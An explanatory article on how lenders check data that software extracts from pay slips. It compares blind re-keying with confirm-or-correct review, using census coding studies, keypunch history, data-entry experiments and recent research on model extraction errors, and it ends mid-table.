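# Checking machine-extracted data: blind re-keying compared with confirm-or-correct review

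## What are the two ways of checking machine-extracted data?

Banks and lenders use software to copy values from pay slips, bank statements and identity documents into an electronic form. Each item of data, such as gross monthly income or date of birth, is called a field. The software gets some fields wrong, so a person usually checks its output before anyone relies on it. There are two basic ways to do this. In blind re-keying, a person types the value from the document without seeing the software's value, and a program compares the two. In confirm-or-correct review, a person sees the software's value and either accepts or changes it. Statistical offices used both methods to check clerks' work before this software existed, and called the first independent verification and the second dependent verification.

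### One pay slip, from scan to loan system

Suppose a mortgage applicant uploads a photograph of her July pay slip. It shows gross pay of 4,350.00, deductions of 1,000.50 and net pay of 3,349.50, and beside them a column of totals for the year so far, where gross pay stands at 30,450.00. (The slip is invented, and it will serve as the example below.)

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, describe what happens next at OCBC, a bank in Singapore that reads pay slips and company accounts for its checks on customers. The system crops and straightens the scan and evens out the contrast. Optical character recognition software then turns the pictures of letters on each page into text. In a long file, a search step picks out the pages likely to hold the wanted items. Those pages go to a vision-language model, a language model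 that takes images as well as text, together with written instructions for each field. For a pay slip, the model returns five values: currency unit, net pay, month, year and commission.

At some stage the software also normalises the values, converting them to a standard form, so that "4,350.00" becomes 4350.00 and "July" becomes 07. Many systems attach a confidence score to each value, which is the system's estimate of how likely the value is to be right. A high score for the characters is weak evidence about anything else, because the system may have read the digits perfectly but taken them from the wrong column. Lonkar (2026) makes this point in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without experiments.

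A person then checks the extracted data before the loan system uses the income figure to work out what the applicant can afford. If the form has 4,850.00 where the slip has 4,350.00, her income looks more than 11% higher than it is.

A program can do some of this checking with arithmetic. Net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions plus any additions, and 4,850.00 fails that test on this slip. But the test needs every term, and OCBC's five pay-slip fields include neither gross pay nor deductions, so it couldn't be run on them. A slip can also fail because the employer's own figures don't add up, as Lonkar notes, and then somebody has to look at the page anyway.

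### The same field under each protocol

Take the gross pay field, and assume that the software has misread the 3 as an 8 and extracted 4,850.00.

Under blind re-keying, the checker's screen shows the image of the pay slip and an empty box labelled "gross monthly pay". She finds the figure on the slip and types 4350. The program puts her entry and the machine's into the same format, so that a comma or a missing ".00" doesn't count as a difference, and compares them. Here they differ, so the field goes to adjudication, the step in which someone decides which entry is right. The adjudicator looks at the slip and both entries and picks 4,350.00. If the entries had matched, the program would have closed the field and nobody would have looked at it again. The first checker never judges the machine's value, because she doesn't see it.

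The adjudicator may be a third person or the typist herself, and may or may not know which entry came from the machine. Re-keying can easily stop being blind by accident, for example if a summary panel elsewhere on the screen shows the typist the extracted income.

Under confirm-or-correct review, the screen shows the same image, but the box already contains 4,850.00. The screen may also show a confidence score, a coloured outline around the value's location on the slip, and a tick box for marking the field as checked. The reviewer compares the value with the slip. If she notices that the 8 is wrong, she types over it; if not, she accepts the value. The program has no second reading to compare with the first and records only whether she changed the value, so the record of an acceptance is the same whether she looked carefully at the slip or only glanced at the box.

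OCBC uses confirm-or-correct review. Han and colleagues report that the bank's analysts must confirm or correct every extracted field before the bank makes a decision, which they describe as a regulatory requirement that existed regardless of their system. The model can add a short remark where a value may be ambiguous.

| | Blind re-keying | Confirm-or-correct review |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | Document and an empty box | Document and a filled box |
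| What the person does | Finds the value and types it | Compares the value with the document, then accepts or changes it |
| What the software compares | The typed entry with the extracted one | Nothing; it logs any change |
| How a wrong value gets through | Both entries have the same error, or the adjudicator picks the wrong one | The reviewer accepts it |
| How a right value gets spoiled | The typist makes a slip and the adjudicator sides with it | The reviewer changes it |

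The second-to-last row lists the main worry about each protocol. For blind re-keying, it is shared error, where both readers make the same mistake, usually because the document or the instructions mislead them both. For confirm-or-correct review, it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Experiments are needed to measure how often either happens.

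### How extraction errors look to a reviewer

For someone checking at a screen, how an extraction error looks matters more than which step caused it. An engineer would sort the errors by step. Sorted by how they look, the errors in the invented pay slip are of five kinds.

| Kind of error | On the slip | In the form | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Gross pay 4,350.00 | 4,850.00 | An ordinary amount, one digit off |
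| Right number from the wrong line | Gross pay 4,350.00, net pay 3,349.50 | Gross pay 3,349.50 | A number that really is on the slip |
| Missing value | Commission 200.00 | Empty | The same blank as on a slip with no commission |
| Wrong normalisation | Pay date 03/07/2026, meaning 3 July | 7 March 2026 | A valid date made of the right digits |
| Plausible invented value | Employer's name unreadable | A tidy company name | Nothing unusual, unless she looks for the name on the slip |

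Models often extract a value from the wrong place when a page holds several of the same type. In tests on bank cheques reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 304 true dates, almost all of them, but also returned 686 other strings as dates. Models fine-tuned on cheques did much better because they had learned to copy from the one region where the date belongs. A pay slip has a pay date, start and end dates for the pay period, and often a hiring date, so a model could make the same mistake there, though the cheque results don't show how often.

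*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of mortgage documents at the Canadian bank BMO, gives examples of errors in data extracted from pay slips. In one, the slip had no start date for the pay period, and the output used the payment date instead. In another, the output added a subtotal of 1,663.44 to the earnings as a separate item and turned a deduction of 38.44 into an addition, giving a gross pay of 3,365.32 instead of 1,625.00. The examples illustrate types of failure and do not include counts of how often each occurred.

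When a value has been normalised incorrectly, a reviewer can find the right digits on the page and still approve it. Han and colleagues list currency scale among their three main sources of error. Indonesian documents may state amounts in thousands ("ribuan") or millions ("juta"), and missing that label makes the value wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Lonkar recommends storing the printed string and the converted value separately, so that a reviewer can see whether the reading or the conversion went wrong. He also recommends recording "not on the document", "unreadable" and "not applicable" as distinct states, because an empty box could mean any of them.

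### Why newer systems make tidier mistakes

Older character recognition works from the shapes on the page. When it misreads a word, the result often looks broken, such as "Ernp1oyer", and a reviewer can spot the error without looking at the document. This helps with names, employers and job titles, but is little help with amounts, because swapping one digit for another always gives a well-formed number.

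A vision-language model generates text from both the image and what it has learned about which words tend to follow which. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognition errors, such as mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a faded page, from hallucinations, which are fitting words with no visible support on the page. They tested older and newer systems on 175 pages of microfilmed typescript from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, against 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used older program. But where part of a page had no legible text, most of the newer models wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model, even though the prompt had told them to mark unreadable text. Some also replaced clearly legible names of people and countries with other names. Microfilm is much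 harder to read than most pay slips, so the same kind of error can be expected on pay slips, but probably not at the same rate.

Systems can replace printed text with more familiar words even when the page is undamaged. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed clean pages on which they had altered about 5% of the characters, for instance by shuffling the letters inside words, and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. They then measured what share of the mistakes on shuffled English words restored the normal spelling. The share was zero for the two older recognition programs and ranged from zero (Gemini 3 Flash) to 58.63% (olmOCR-2-7B) for the vision-language models, so the error is common among newer models but not universal. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports a case in which DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the clearly printed word "Squeaker" as "Square".

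This applies only partly to money. Lee and colleagues tested prose, and when they replaced a word's letters at random, the one model they examined closely never restored the original, presumably because nothing on the page suggested a likelier word. An amount is more like a random string than a misspelling, though an unusual surname is closer to what they tested. But an amount also has context, which is the rest of the sum. In another example from Shu and colleagues, the deductions on a slip came to 7,733.44, but the slip stated a total of 7,633.44. The faulty output changed one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50, which made the deductions match the stated total, so an arithmetic check would not catch the error.

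The BMO study does report figures for unsupported content in general. Such content appeared in 1% to 3% of responses to simple extraction questions, depending on the set-up, and in 18% to 33% of responses to questions that needed several steps of reasoning. All the responses came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which its maker has since replaced several times.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that tidy text can hide wrong facts. The study tested 13 systems on 9,481 facts from 859 pages of financial documents, mostly contracts and company filings. The systems reproduced between 65.68% and 97.23% of the facts correctly, and two systems whose word-overlap scores differed by only 0.12 points were 7.22 points apart on facts. The systems did worst on numbers and currency units. The study counts "(1,200)" copied as "1,200" as an error because the brackets mean a negative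 amount.

Newer systems also make errors that anyone would notice. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) saw vision-language models repeat themselves endlessly, emit stray formatting code and switch to the wrong alphabet on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. The older programs did none of this. These errors are easy for a reviewer to catch. In form-filling, the harder ones are answers that fit the form perfectly but misstate the report. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models with a human research assistant on 49 ultrasound reports of 185 fields each, and the best model's errors were often of this kind. The assistant's errors were mostly breaches of the entry rules, such as failing to split a correctly read three-part measurement across its three boxes.

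### Measuring a check: 1,000 loan files

The later comparison of the protocols uses a hypothetical example in which a lender has 1,000 loan files of 30 fields each. The software gets 1% of the fields wrong, which makes 300 wrong values among 30,000.

The 1% is the prevalence, the share of checked fields that are wrong before the check. This assumption is fairly optimistic. OCBC's best configuration got 96.92% of pay-slip fields right before human correction, and at that rate the 30,000 fields would contain about 920 errors. The human research assistant in the ultrasound study scored 98.40%, which would leave 480 errors.

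The detection rate is the share of wrong fields that the check catches. A false correction is a right value that the checker changes to a wrong one. The residual error rate is the share of fields still wrong after checking and correction, and it depends on both. Write p for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the share of right values that suffer a false correction. If every caught error receives the right value, then

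residual error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes one in a thousand right values. It misses 60 of the 300 wrong values and spoils about 30 of the 29,700 right ones. The lender ends up with about 90 wrong values, a residual error rate of 0.3%, and the checker introduced a third of them. Because right values are so numerous, even a tiny rate of false corrections matters, and a study that reports only detection rates omits it.

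A 1% error rate means a reviewer will see one wrong value in every hundred fields, or about one in every three files. If errors fall independently, about 740 of the 1,000 files contain none. But real errors tend to cluster. In the ultrasound study, the best model averaged 86.02% accuracy but fell below 65% on a few oddly formatted or complicated reports. If errors clustered like that here, the same 300 would be in fewer files, and a reviewer would go through longer stretches with no errors to find.

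## What did census and keypunch offices learn about checking?

A few of the offices that processed punched cards and census forms measured how many errors each protocol left behind.

### The card verifier

In the 1950s, a company with IBM equipment could re-key data blind on a purpose-built machine. A keypunch operator typed the data from paper forms, and her machine recorded each character as holes in one of the 80 columns of a card. A second operator put the card into a card verifier, the IBM 056, and typed the same data again. IT History Society's *IBM 056 Card Verifier* dates the machine to 1949. Its keyboard was like the keypunch's, but it sensed the existing holes with pins rather than punching data, and compared them, column by column, with the keys the second operator pressed.

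When a keystroke did not match the punches in a column, the verifying machine cut a notch in the top edge of the card at that column. According to IBM's maintenance manual *Card Verifier Type 56* (1952), the machine cut a notch in the right-hand edge after column 80 only if the whole card was correct. A clerk could therefore sort good cards from bad by their edges alone.

A notch showed where the two operators differed, but not which of them was wrong. The second operator might have hit the wrong key. The patent *Record card verifying machine* addresses one form of this problem. A fast typist might press the next key before she noticed a mismatch, so the machine briefly locked that key, cancelled its effect and released it, letting her choose the next keystroke carefully. If the mismatch remained, someone had to check the form, as an adjudicator does today.

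Offices gave the second pass to a different operator to minimize systematic errors, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 026 Key Punch*. An operator who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 will probably do so again, and the card then passes because her keystroke matches the wrong hole. Snap Surveys' *Verifying data entry*, a help page for survey software, still advises against letting operators verify their own input because they often repeat their mistakes. Neither source gives figures, but by the same reasoning, a second reading in any blind check helps only to the extent that its errors can differ from those of the first.

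The drawback of re-keying was the labour. An expert could punch about 200 cards an hour, so 1,000 cards took five hours, and keying them again presumably took about as long. Banks and the military re-keyed anyway because their transcription errors could have serious consequences. Columbia University never had a verifier, as far as the historian of its computing knows.

Later projects saved labour by re-keying only a sample. *Data-Entry and Verification in the Minnesota Sample* (Block and Star, 1995) describes how a team typed in handwritten US census returns from 1880 and then from 1850. A second operator re-entered one reel of microfilm in ten, a program compared the two versions field by field, and a research assistant corrected the original where necessary. The team found errors in 0.66% of ages and 0.09% of entries for sex for 1880, and in 1.02% and 0.19% respectively for 1850. Re-keying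 a tenth of the reels gave an error rate for the whole collection but corrected only that tenth.

The figures also depended on what the team counted as a difference. The error rate for the city field was 0.07% for 1880, where the team treated "Covington" and "Covington Township" as the same city, and 1.90% for 1850, where it counted them as different. A lender that re-keys employers' names must likewise decide whether "Ltd" and "Limited" match. The adjudicator will spend her day on harmless variants if the rule is too strict, but if it is too loose, the program may close a field that names the wrong company.

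### Dependent and independent verification

Census offices also had to check a harder kind of work, called coding. A respondent writes "brain surgeon" on a form, and a coder looks up the occupation in a classification and assigns its number, say 411. The answers are often vague and the classifications detailed, so coders make many more errors than typists. Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that error rates of 10% to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Loan processing involves both kinds of work. Copying net pay from a payslip is like keying, while deciding whether a deposit on a bank statement counts as salary is more like coding.

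Lyberg defines versions of the two protocols for checking codes. In dependent verification, a verifier sees the first coder's code and keeps or changes it, as in confirm-or-correct review. In independent verification, at least one other coder codes the same answer blind, and a fixed rule picks the final code.

With paper forms, it took some effort to keep the second coder from seeing the first coder's codes. An office could mask each code before passing the form on, which was clumsy, or photocopy the forms, which was expensive. Lyberg preferred to have coders write on separate sheets and let a computer match them.

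For the 1960 US census, three people independently coded each item in the verification sample, and the majority decided. An item that gets three different codes has no majority and needs special treatment. Once the first two coders agree, the third can't change the outcome, so the US and Swedish censuses of 1970 had two people code each item and a third code it only if the first two disagreed.

*An Overview of the Quality Control Program for the National Center*, by Kenneth Harris of the National Center for Health Statistics, gives figures from US death certificates for the saving from using a third coder only when the first two disagree. When three people coded the same medical conditions, all three agreed on 90.3% of the codes, and two out of three agreed on about 9%. In a 2–1 split, each coder is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the first two agree in a third of those cases. The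 first two coders therefore agree on 93.3% of the codes (90.3% + 3%), and only the remaining 6.7% need a third person. The centre switched to the two-coder system in 1982 and took smaller samples at the same time. The two changes together cut the staff time spent on these checks by 75%.

Coders can still agree on a wrong code. Lyberg cites a British test from 1977 in which an expert reviewed occupation codes that most coders had agreed on and judged between 0.7% and 1.8% of them wrong. He also repeats Harris's example of how this can happen. Under one instruction, coders assign 111 for diagnosis X, and under a later one, they change 111 to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two coders who never reach the later instruction both write 111 and outvote the colleague who did. Similarly, two typists could enter the same wrong gross pay if both forgot a lender's rule to leave out expenses.

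When the Swedish office traced the causes of wrong industry codes in its Labour Force Survey, it could blame only about 24% of them entirely on the coder. Most came from the classification or from the aids that coders used to apply it. Every coder works with the same classification and aids, so a second coder's opinion offers little protection against these errors.

### How many errors did the Swedish verifiers leave?

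For its 1965 census, the Swedish office used dependent verification without considering other methods. Results from the US Census Bureau raised doubts about this method, and in 1967 the office studied how well its verifiers had done. It drew samples of verified forms from four groups covering about 70% of the population. Three especially skilled coders each coded the forms again, without seeing one another's work. If at least two agreed, the office treated their code as correct; otherwise an expert decided. The office could then compare this reference code with the original coder's choice and with the code recorded after verification.

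Lyberg gives the counts for an easy item and a difficult one, both from the same sample.

| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Codes with a majority reference code | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

After verification, nearly 10% of the industry codes were still wrong. In every sample, the verifiers fell far short of removing all the errors, and the office adopted a rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes pass dependent verification unchanged. Lyberg attributes this to the influence of the code already on the form on the verifier's judgement.

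The reductions in the table are net figures. The remaining errors include any right codes that verifiers changed to wrong ones, so verifiers may have caught more than 10 of the 19 and more than 27 of the 80, though the counts don't show how much more.

The reference codes raise a bigger doubt. The three skilled coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 relationship codes, but they were unanimous on only 86% of the industry codes. When they split 2–1, an original coder who had chosen the minority code was marked wrong. Lyberg calls this "a dubious procedure". It probably overstates the original error rate and makes the verifiers look less effective than they were, because a verifier who left a defensible code alone was counted as missing an error. The original study therefore graded disagreements by seriousness, with the mildest grade for codes that matched one of the three. Better judges would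 not have solved the problem, since even the expert coders in the 1970 census often gave a different code when they saw the same form again. The 34% for industry is therefore rather uncertain. The 53% for relationship is based on more reliable reference codes but only 19 errors.

If half the errors get through regardless of who checks, the quality of the first entry matters more than the checker's skill. Lyberg gives the example of two groups of coders, one with a 10% error rate and one with 20%. Offices normally have the weaker group code and the stronger group verify, which leaves 10% of codes wrong. Reversing the roles leaves only 5% wrong. Planners suggested the reversal for the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but managers resisted it. The calculation assumes that weak coders find errors as well as strong ones do. Lyberg thought the detection rate was fairly stable in practice, though he also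 writes that it depends on the verifier's skill, and his own figures differ a good deal between items. Likewise, if a lender's reviewers miss half the wrong values, halving the software's errors does as much good as raising the reviewers' detection rate from 50% to 75%.

Half is a worse result for a lender than for a census. Errors in census tables partly cancel out, because some teachers are coded as nurses and some nurses as teachers. But an understated income on one person's loan application doesn't make up for an overstated income on another's. Lyberg makes the same point about administrative records, where each error can affect the person concerned, and he expected offices to use independent verification for them more often in future. By 1986 independent verification had more or less replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden, although it cost more, took longer, and left supervisors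 slower to notice when a coder's work got worse.

### American death certificates

About 26 coders at the US National Center for Health Statistics coded the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. One coder handled each batch of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, and two others independently coded a tenth of it. If the first coder's error rate on that sample was above 5%, someone else recoded the whole batch. The centre relied on these error rates, but nobody had thoroughly tested whether they were accurate.

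In *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, Harris and French (1980) used samples from 30 of the 472 lots that the centre processed between July 1974 and March 1975. The samples contained 8,973 certificates, which three coders had already coded in the usual way. Three more people then coded each sample. One was a dependent verifier who could see the first coder's work. Another was an expert who worked blind and whose codes served as the standard. The last was an expert who, like an adjudicator, could see the codes of the first coder and one colleague.

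They then calculated what share of the first coder's work each way of checking would report as wrong.

| Way of checking | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Blind expert, adjusted for her own errors | 4.27% |
| Three-way independent verification | 3.75% |
| Dependent verification, adjusted for a difference in rules | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders and an expert adjudicator | 3.05% |

The best estimate of the true rate is 4.27%. Before adjustment, the blind expert's codes implied a rate of 5.37%, but Harris and French decided that 303 of the errors she found were her own. When the two experts disagreed, they usually went with the one backed by at least three of the other four coders. Their standard of truth was therefore partly a majority vote, like the Swedish one.

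All three routine systems reported too few errors. The three-way system did so because the majority was sometimes wrong. When the coders split 2–1, the blind expert accepted the minority's code in more than 23% of cases, sometimes along with the majority's. If the outvoted coder was the only one right, the system recorded one error for her and none for her two colleagues.

With two coders and an adjudicator, errors escaped because nobody reviewed the codes on which the coders agreed. The coders differed on 2,055 of 27,952 codes, and among these the adjudicator found 852 errors by the first coder. By the blind expert's standard, the first coder had made about 1,180 errors. So even if the adjudicator was right about all 852, this method caught no more than about 72% of the errors. In the remaining cases, both coders had chosen the same wrong code or the adjudicator had sided with the first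 coder. The coding was medical and difficult, with ambiguous instructions, and the percentage would probably be higher for printed amounts. But the result shows that keeping the second coder blind is not enough when the work needs judgement.

In dependent verification, the verifiers caught 811 of the 1,180 errors, or 69%, and missed 369. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, so they reported 1,168 errors in total. By coincidence, the false alarms nearly offset the missed errors, and the error rate before the adjustment was 4.24%, almost exactly the true one. Dependent verification also seems to do surprisingly well in the table, where its adjusted rate is nearly the same as the three-way system's.

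In the data themselves, mistakes in opposite directions add up rather than cancel out. If the centre had adopted the verifiers' codes, the 369 missed errors and the 357 false corrections would have left 726 wrong codes, only 38% fewer than before. That count may be too high, because in some of the 357 cases two codes were acceptable and the verifier preferred the other one. Harris and French estimated that about 156 of the reported errors were of this kind, and leaving them out gives the 3.67% in the table. Without that adjustment, the verifiers changed about 1.3% of the right codes. At that rate, a reviewer checking the 29,700 right values in the hypothetical loan files would change about 400 of them to wrong values, more than the 300 errors the software made.

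### Why these verifiers did unusually well

A detection rate of 69% is near the top of the range for dependent verification. Other studies that Harris and French cite found that verifiers caught between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was.

The verifiers in the study knew that they were part of a special project and that others would analyse their work closely, and they had no productivity targets. In 1973, when the centre had used dependent verification to save time, it paid significant cash awards to coders with above-average output, and hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers' decisions. A verifier had to retype only the records that she changed, so agreeing with the first coder was the fastest way to work. The verifiers in the study were also ten of the most accurate coders in the unit, though the centre had tended to give verification to its better coders in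 1973 as well.

The rules about ambiguous cases had changed too. In 1973 a verifier could replace a code with one she preferred without charging the first coder with an error, but in the study every change counted as an error. This helps explain why the verifiers reported so many errors in correct codes, whereas earlier studies had found almost no false corrections.

Results differed under ordinary working conditions. In 1973, dependent verification gave an error rate of 2.5% for all medical coding. In 1974, three-way independent verification gave 3.2%, with virtually the same staff and instructions. The rate probably rose because verifiers had let many errors through in 1973, rather than because coders made over a quarter more errors in 1974. This comparison of two years wasn't an experiment, and it measures reported errors rather than the share of errors that verifiers caught. Later trials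 with typed research data compare the protocols more directly.

Harris and French concluded that dependent verification could come close to the three-way system if the verifiers were among the best coders, knew that someone would review their work and had no time pressure. They doubted that an office could maintain these conditions. The best coders are more useful doing the original coding, offices often choose dependent verification because they are short of time, and reviewing the verifiers requires more staff, which uses up the savings. A lender that pays its reviewers by the file and rarely checks their decisions creates the same conditions as in 1973, with time pressure and little review.

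The comparison has limits. The verifiers were checking their colleagues' work, and people may trust software more or less than they trust a colleague. The verifiers also came across about one error in every 23 codes, while a reviewer of good extraction software might see one in every 100 fields.

### Age, sex and place of birth

The coding studies are most informative about items that need judgement, while many of the fields on a pay slip or passport need very little. Harris generally favours independent verification, but he writes that studies at the Census Bureau and his own centre found dependent verification more effective for simple items such as sex, age and place of birth. It worked much less well for medical conditions, which take long training to code.

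A plausible reason for the difference is that medical codes take more work to check than dates. A verifier can compare a printed date of birth with the one in the file at a glance, and a mismatch is unambiguous. To check a medical code properly, she has to read the certificate, apply the instructions and work out the code herself, repeating the original coder's work. Accepting a code because it looks reasonable therefore saves her far more effort than accepting a date unchecked.

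But "more effective" may mean only that verifiers did better on simple items than on medical codes, and Harris gives no detection rates for the simple items. The Swedish results support that weaker reading. Verifiers did better on the one-digit relationship code than on industry, but still left 9 of 19 errors in place. The Minnesota figures also show that simple items can be hard to read, since typists made errors in up to 1% of ages in old handwriting.

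For a lender, this suggests grouping fields by the kind of work needed to check them, instead of by data type. Checking a printed date of birth on a passport is a simple comparison. Checking gross monthly income takes more judgement than it may seem to, because the reviewer has to work out which of several amounts on the slip to use and whether it covers a week or a month.

### When the checkers' own errors distort the figures

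Statistical offices checked coding with rules that factories had developed for judging a batch of goods from a sample. The rules work well when the inspector is nearly always right, as when measuring the diameter of a nut, but coders and verifiers are wrong much more often. George Minton, a mathematical statistician at the US Census Bureau, addressed this problem in a 1969 paper, *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing*, which both Lyberg and Harris cite. A checker can miss errors, change right values to wrong ones, or notice a wrong value and replace it with another wrong one. The earlier formula for the residual error rate leaves out this last case.

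Harris shows how much a checker's misses can matter when an office accepts or rejects work based on a sample. Suppose the office checks 90 codes from each batch and accepts the batch if it finds no more than 7 errors. If 14% of the codes in a batch are wrong, the sample will contain about 13 errors on average. A checker who finds every error will accept such a batch 5.3% of the time, while one who misses half will typically find 6 or 7 and accept it 70.6% of the time. The two checkers reach much the same decisions on batches with few errors, so the weaker checker does the most harm on bad batches.

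A lender has the same problem if it uses its reviewers' corrections to measure the software's accuracy. If reviewers miss half of the 300 wrong values in the hypothetical loan files and change no right ones, the lender will count 150 corrections and calculate an error rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. If the reviewers later become less careful, the number of corrections will fall and the software will seem to have improved. To tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers have become less careful, the lender needs a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers, such as having someone re-key a random sample of the accepted fields without seeing the accepted values.

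## Which protocol catches more errors in controlled comparisons?

Census and health offices judged their protocols on real work, so staff skill and work pressure often varied along with the method. Psychologists and clinical-trial researchers later ran better-controlled comparisons, some with random assignment, on the simpler task of copying answers from paper forms into a computer.

In their papers, double entry means someone types the data a second time and a program flags the differences. It corresponds to blind re-keying, although in the student experiments the second typist settled the mismatches herself. In visual checking, a person compares the typed values on the screen with the paper original and corrects any errors she notices. This is close to confirm-or-correct review, except that a typist, not software, produced the values.

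### Students typing questionnaires

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry (typing the data once with no check). Each student trained in the assigned method and then entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. The visual-checking group finished with about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group (2958% more) and did not do significantly better than the single-entry group.

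The comparison with single entry is the more surprising of the two, since Swedish census verifiers who could see the earlier code still removed a third to a half of the errors. Visual checking may still have caught some errors here. If a few careless students made most of a group's errors, chance differences between the groups could hide a modest benefit. The visual checkers were also checking their own typing, so they could easily repeat their misreadings. But the double-entry students typed both versions themselves, so they could repeat their misreadings too, and they still did far better.

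Barchard and Pace also calculated how the errors would have affected a researcher's results. Among the visual checkers, 66% ended up with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and some of the students' values were off by more than 0.40.

### Checking a file that someone else typed

*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, a 2011 conference poster by Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to the job of a lender's reviewer, who checks values that she didn't produce. The researchers typed 20 paper sheets of 34 items each into a spreadsheet and deliberately added errors, which 38 students at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas then tried to find. One group typed all the sheets again, and the program highlighted any entry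 that differed from the first. A second group compared the screen with the paper by eye. In the third group, each student checked the screen while the experimenter read the paper answers aloud. The student could ask to hear an item again.

| Method | Students | Average number of correct entries, out of 680 | Average number of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 679.53 | 0.47 |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 678.86 | 1.14 |
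| Visual checking | 12 | 667.58 | 12.42 |

Visual checking left about 26 times as many errors as double entry, with residual error rates of 1.8% and 0.07%. Johnson and colleagues give the ratio as 14 in their poster's summary, which doesn't match their own averages. They also call the difference between reading aloud and visual checking statistically significant there, but it was not. Reading aloud left fewer errors, but only seven students were in that group. Johnson and colleagues don't say how many errors they planted, so detection rates can't be calculated from their averages.

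Eight years later, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They planted errors in the data from 20 sheets and randomly assigned 412 students to four ways of finding them. The new method was solo read aloud, in which a person checks the data aloud without a partner. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate. Solo read aloud was faster but less accurate, and it beat visual checking on only one type of data. Reading aloud with a partner had looked nearly as good as double entry in the small experiment, but here it often did substantially worse than reading alone.

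The double-entry students still left some errors. In every case, the student had made the two sets of entries match, sometimes by putting a new error into the data. Suppose the file correctly has 4,350 for gross pay and the student types 4,530. The program reports a mismatch, which she can clear by changing either number. If she changes the one in the file without checking the slip again, she makes a false correction, and the program no longer reports a mismatch.

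Barchard and colleagues suggest telling people to make their entries match the original sheet rather than the other entry, and perhaps giving the mismatches to someone new. For a lender, that would mean having a separate adjudicator check the mismatches against the pay slip. Where double entry isn't possible, they recommend solo read-aloud or visual checking.

### Professional typists and the time each method takes

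Unlike the Las Vegas students, who worked for course credit, the operators studied by Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) were paid professionals entering medical data. Double entry detected significantly more errors than a reading-aloud check, in which speech software read out the data. The detection rate also differed significantly depending on whether the original operator or someone else did the check.

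Double entry, the better method, took longer. Kawado and colleagues recorded a total of 74.8 hours for double entry and 57.9 for reading aloud, which is 23% less. Barchard and colleagues also describe double entry as substantially slower than visual checking or reading aloud with a partner, and say this is why many researchers avoid it. A lender can't apply the 23% directly to extracted data, though, because software does the first entry and only the check takes staff time. If both totals include the first typing, the times for the two checks alone differ by more than 23%.

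Greater typing skill may not close the gap in accuracy. Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, cite a 2013 paper by Barchard and Verenikina for the claim that double entry is more accurate whatever the typist's skill. They say this also holds whether one person types everything twice or two people type it once each.

### Adding a scanner to the comparison

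Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared single and double entry by typists with automated scanning, using 398 paper questionnaires from 200 randomly selected Danish hip-replacement patients. The scanning software read tick boxes and one handwritten number, the patient's rating of their own health from 0 to 100.

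| Method | Errors in 21,608 tick-box fields | Errors in 297 fields for handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 8 | 2 |
| Double entry | 1 | 1 |
| Automated forms processing | 1 | 3 |

Double entry and the scanner were both significantly more accurate than single entry on tick boxes. The handwriting counts are too small to show whether the methods differ.

When the scanner's software couldn't interpret an answer, it stopped until an operator had looked at the form and chosen a code. The figures in the last row therefore describe the scanner combined with a person who saw only the doubtful cases. The operator was needed for about one in five of the handwritten numbers, but for no more than 2.22% of the tick-box items on any questionnaire. Even with this help, there were three errors in the 99 handwritten numbers.

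Paulsen and colleagues counted a value as correct whenever all three methods produced it, and went back to the paper only when the methods differed. Any error shared by all three went undetected, so the true error rates may be higher.

Paulsen and colleagues did not test visual checking or use a typist to check the scanner, but their counts allow a rough guess at how blind re-keying of the scanned data would have performed. If the scanner's one tick-box error and the eight errors from single entry were in different fields, comparing the two sets would have sent nine of 21,608 fields to an adjudicator and exposed every known error in both. Tick boxes are about the easiest thing for a machine to read, however, and Paulsen and colleagues recommend automated processing only for highly structured forms without dates. Pay slips have several dates, and their layout can differ between employers.

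### Pooled error rates from clinical research

Double entry looks less impressive in a broader survey of the literature. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, searched for papers that reported the accuracy of medical research databases. They found 93, published between 1978 and 2008, and pooled the results of 84 after removing outliers.

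| Method | Pooled error rate | Lowest and highest, per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
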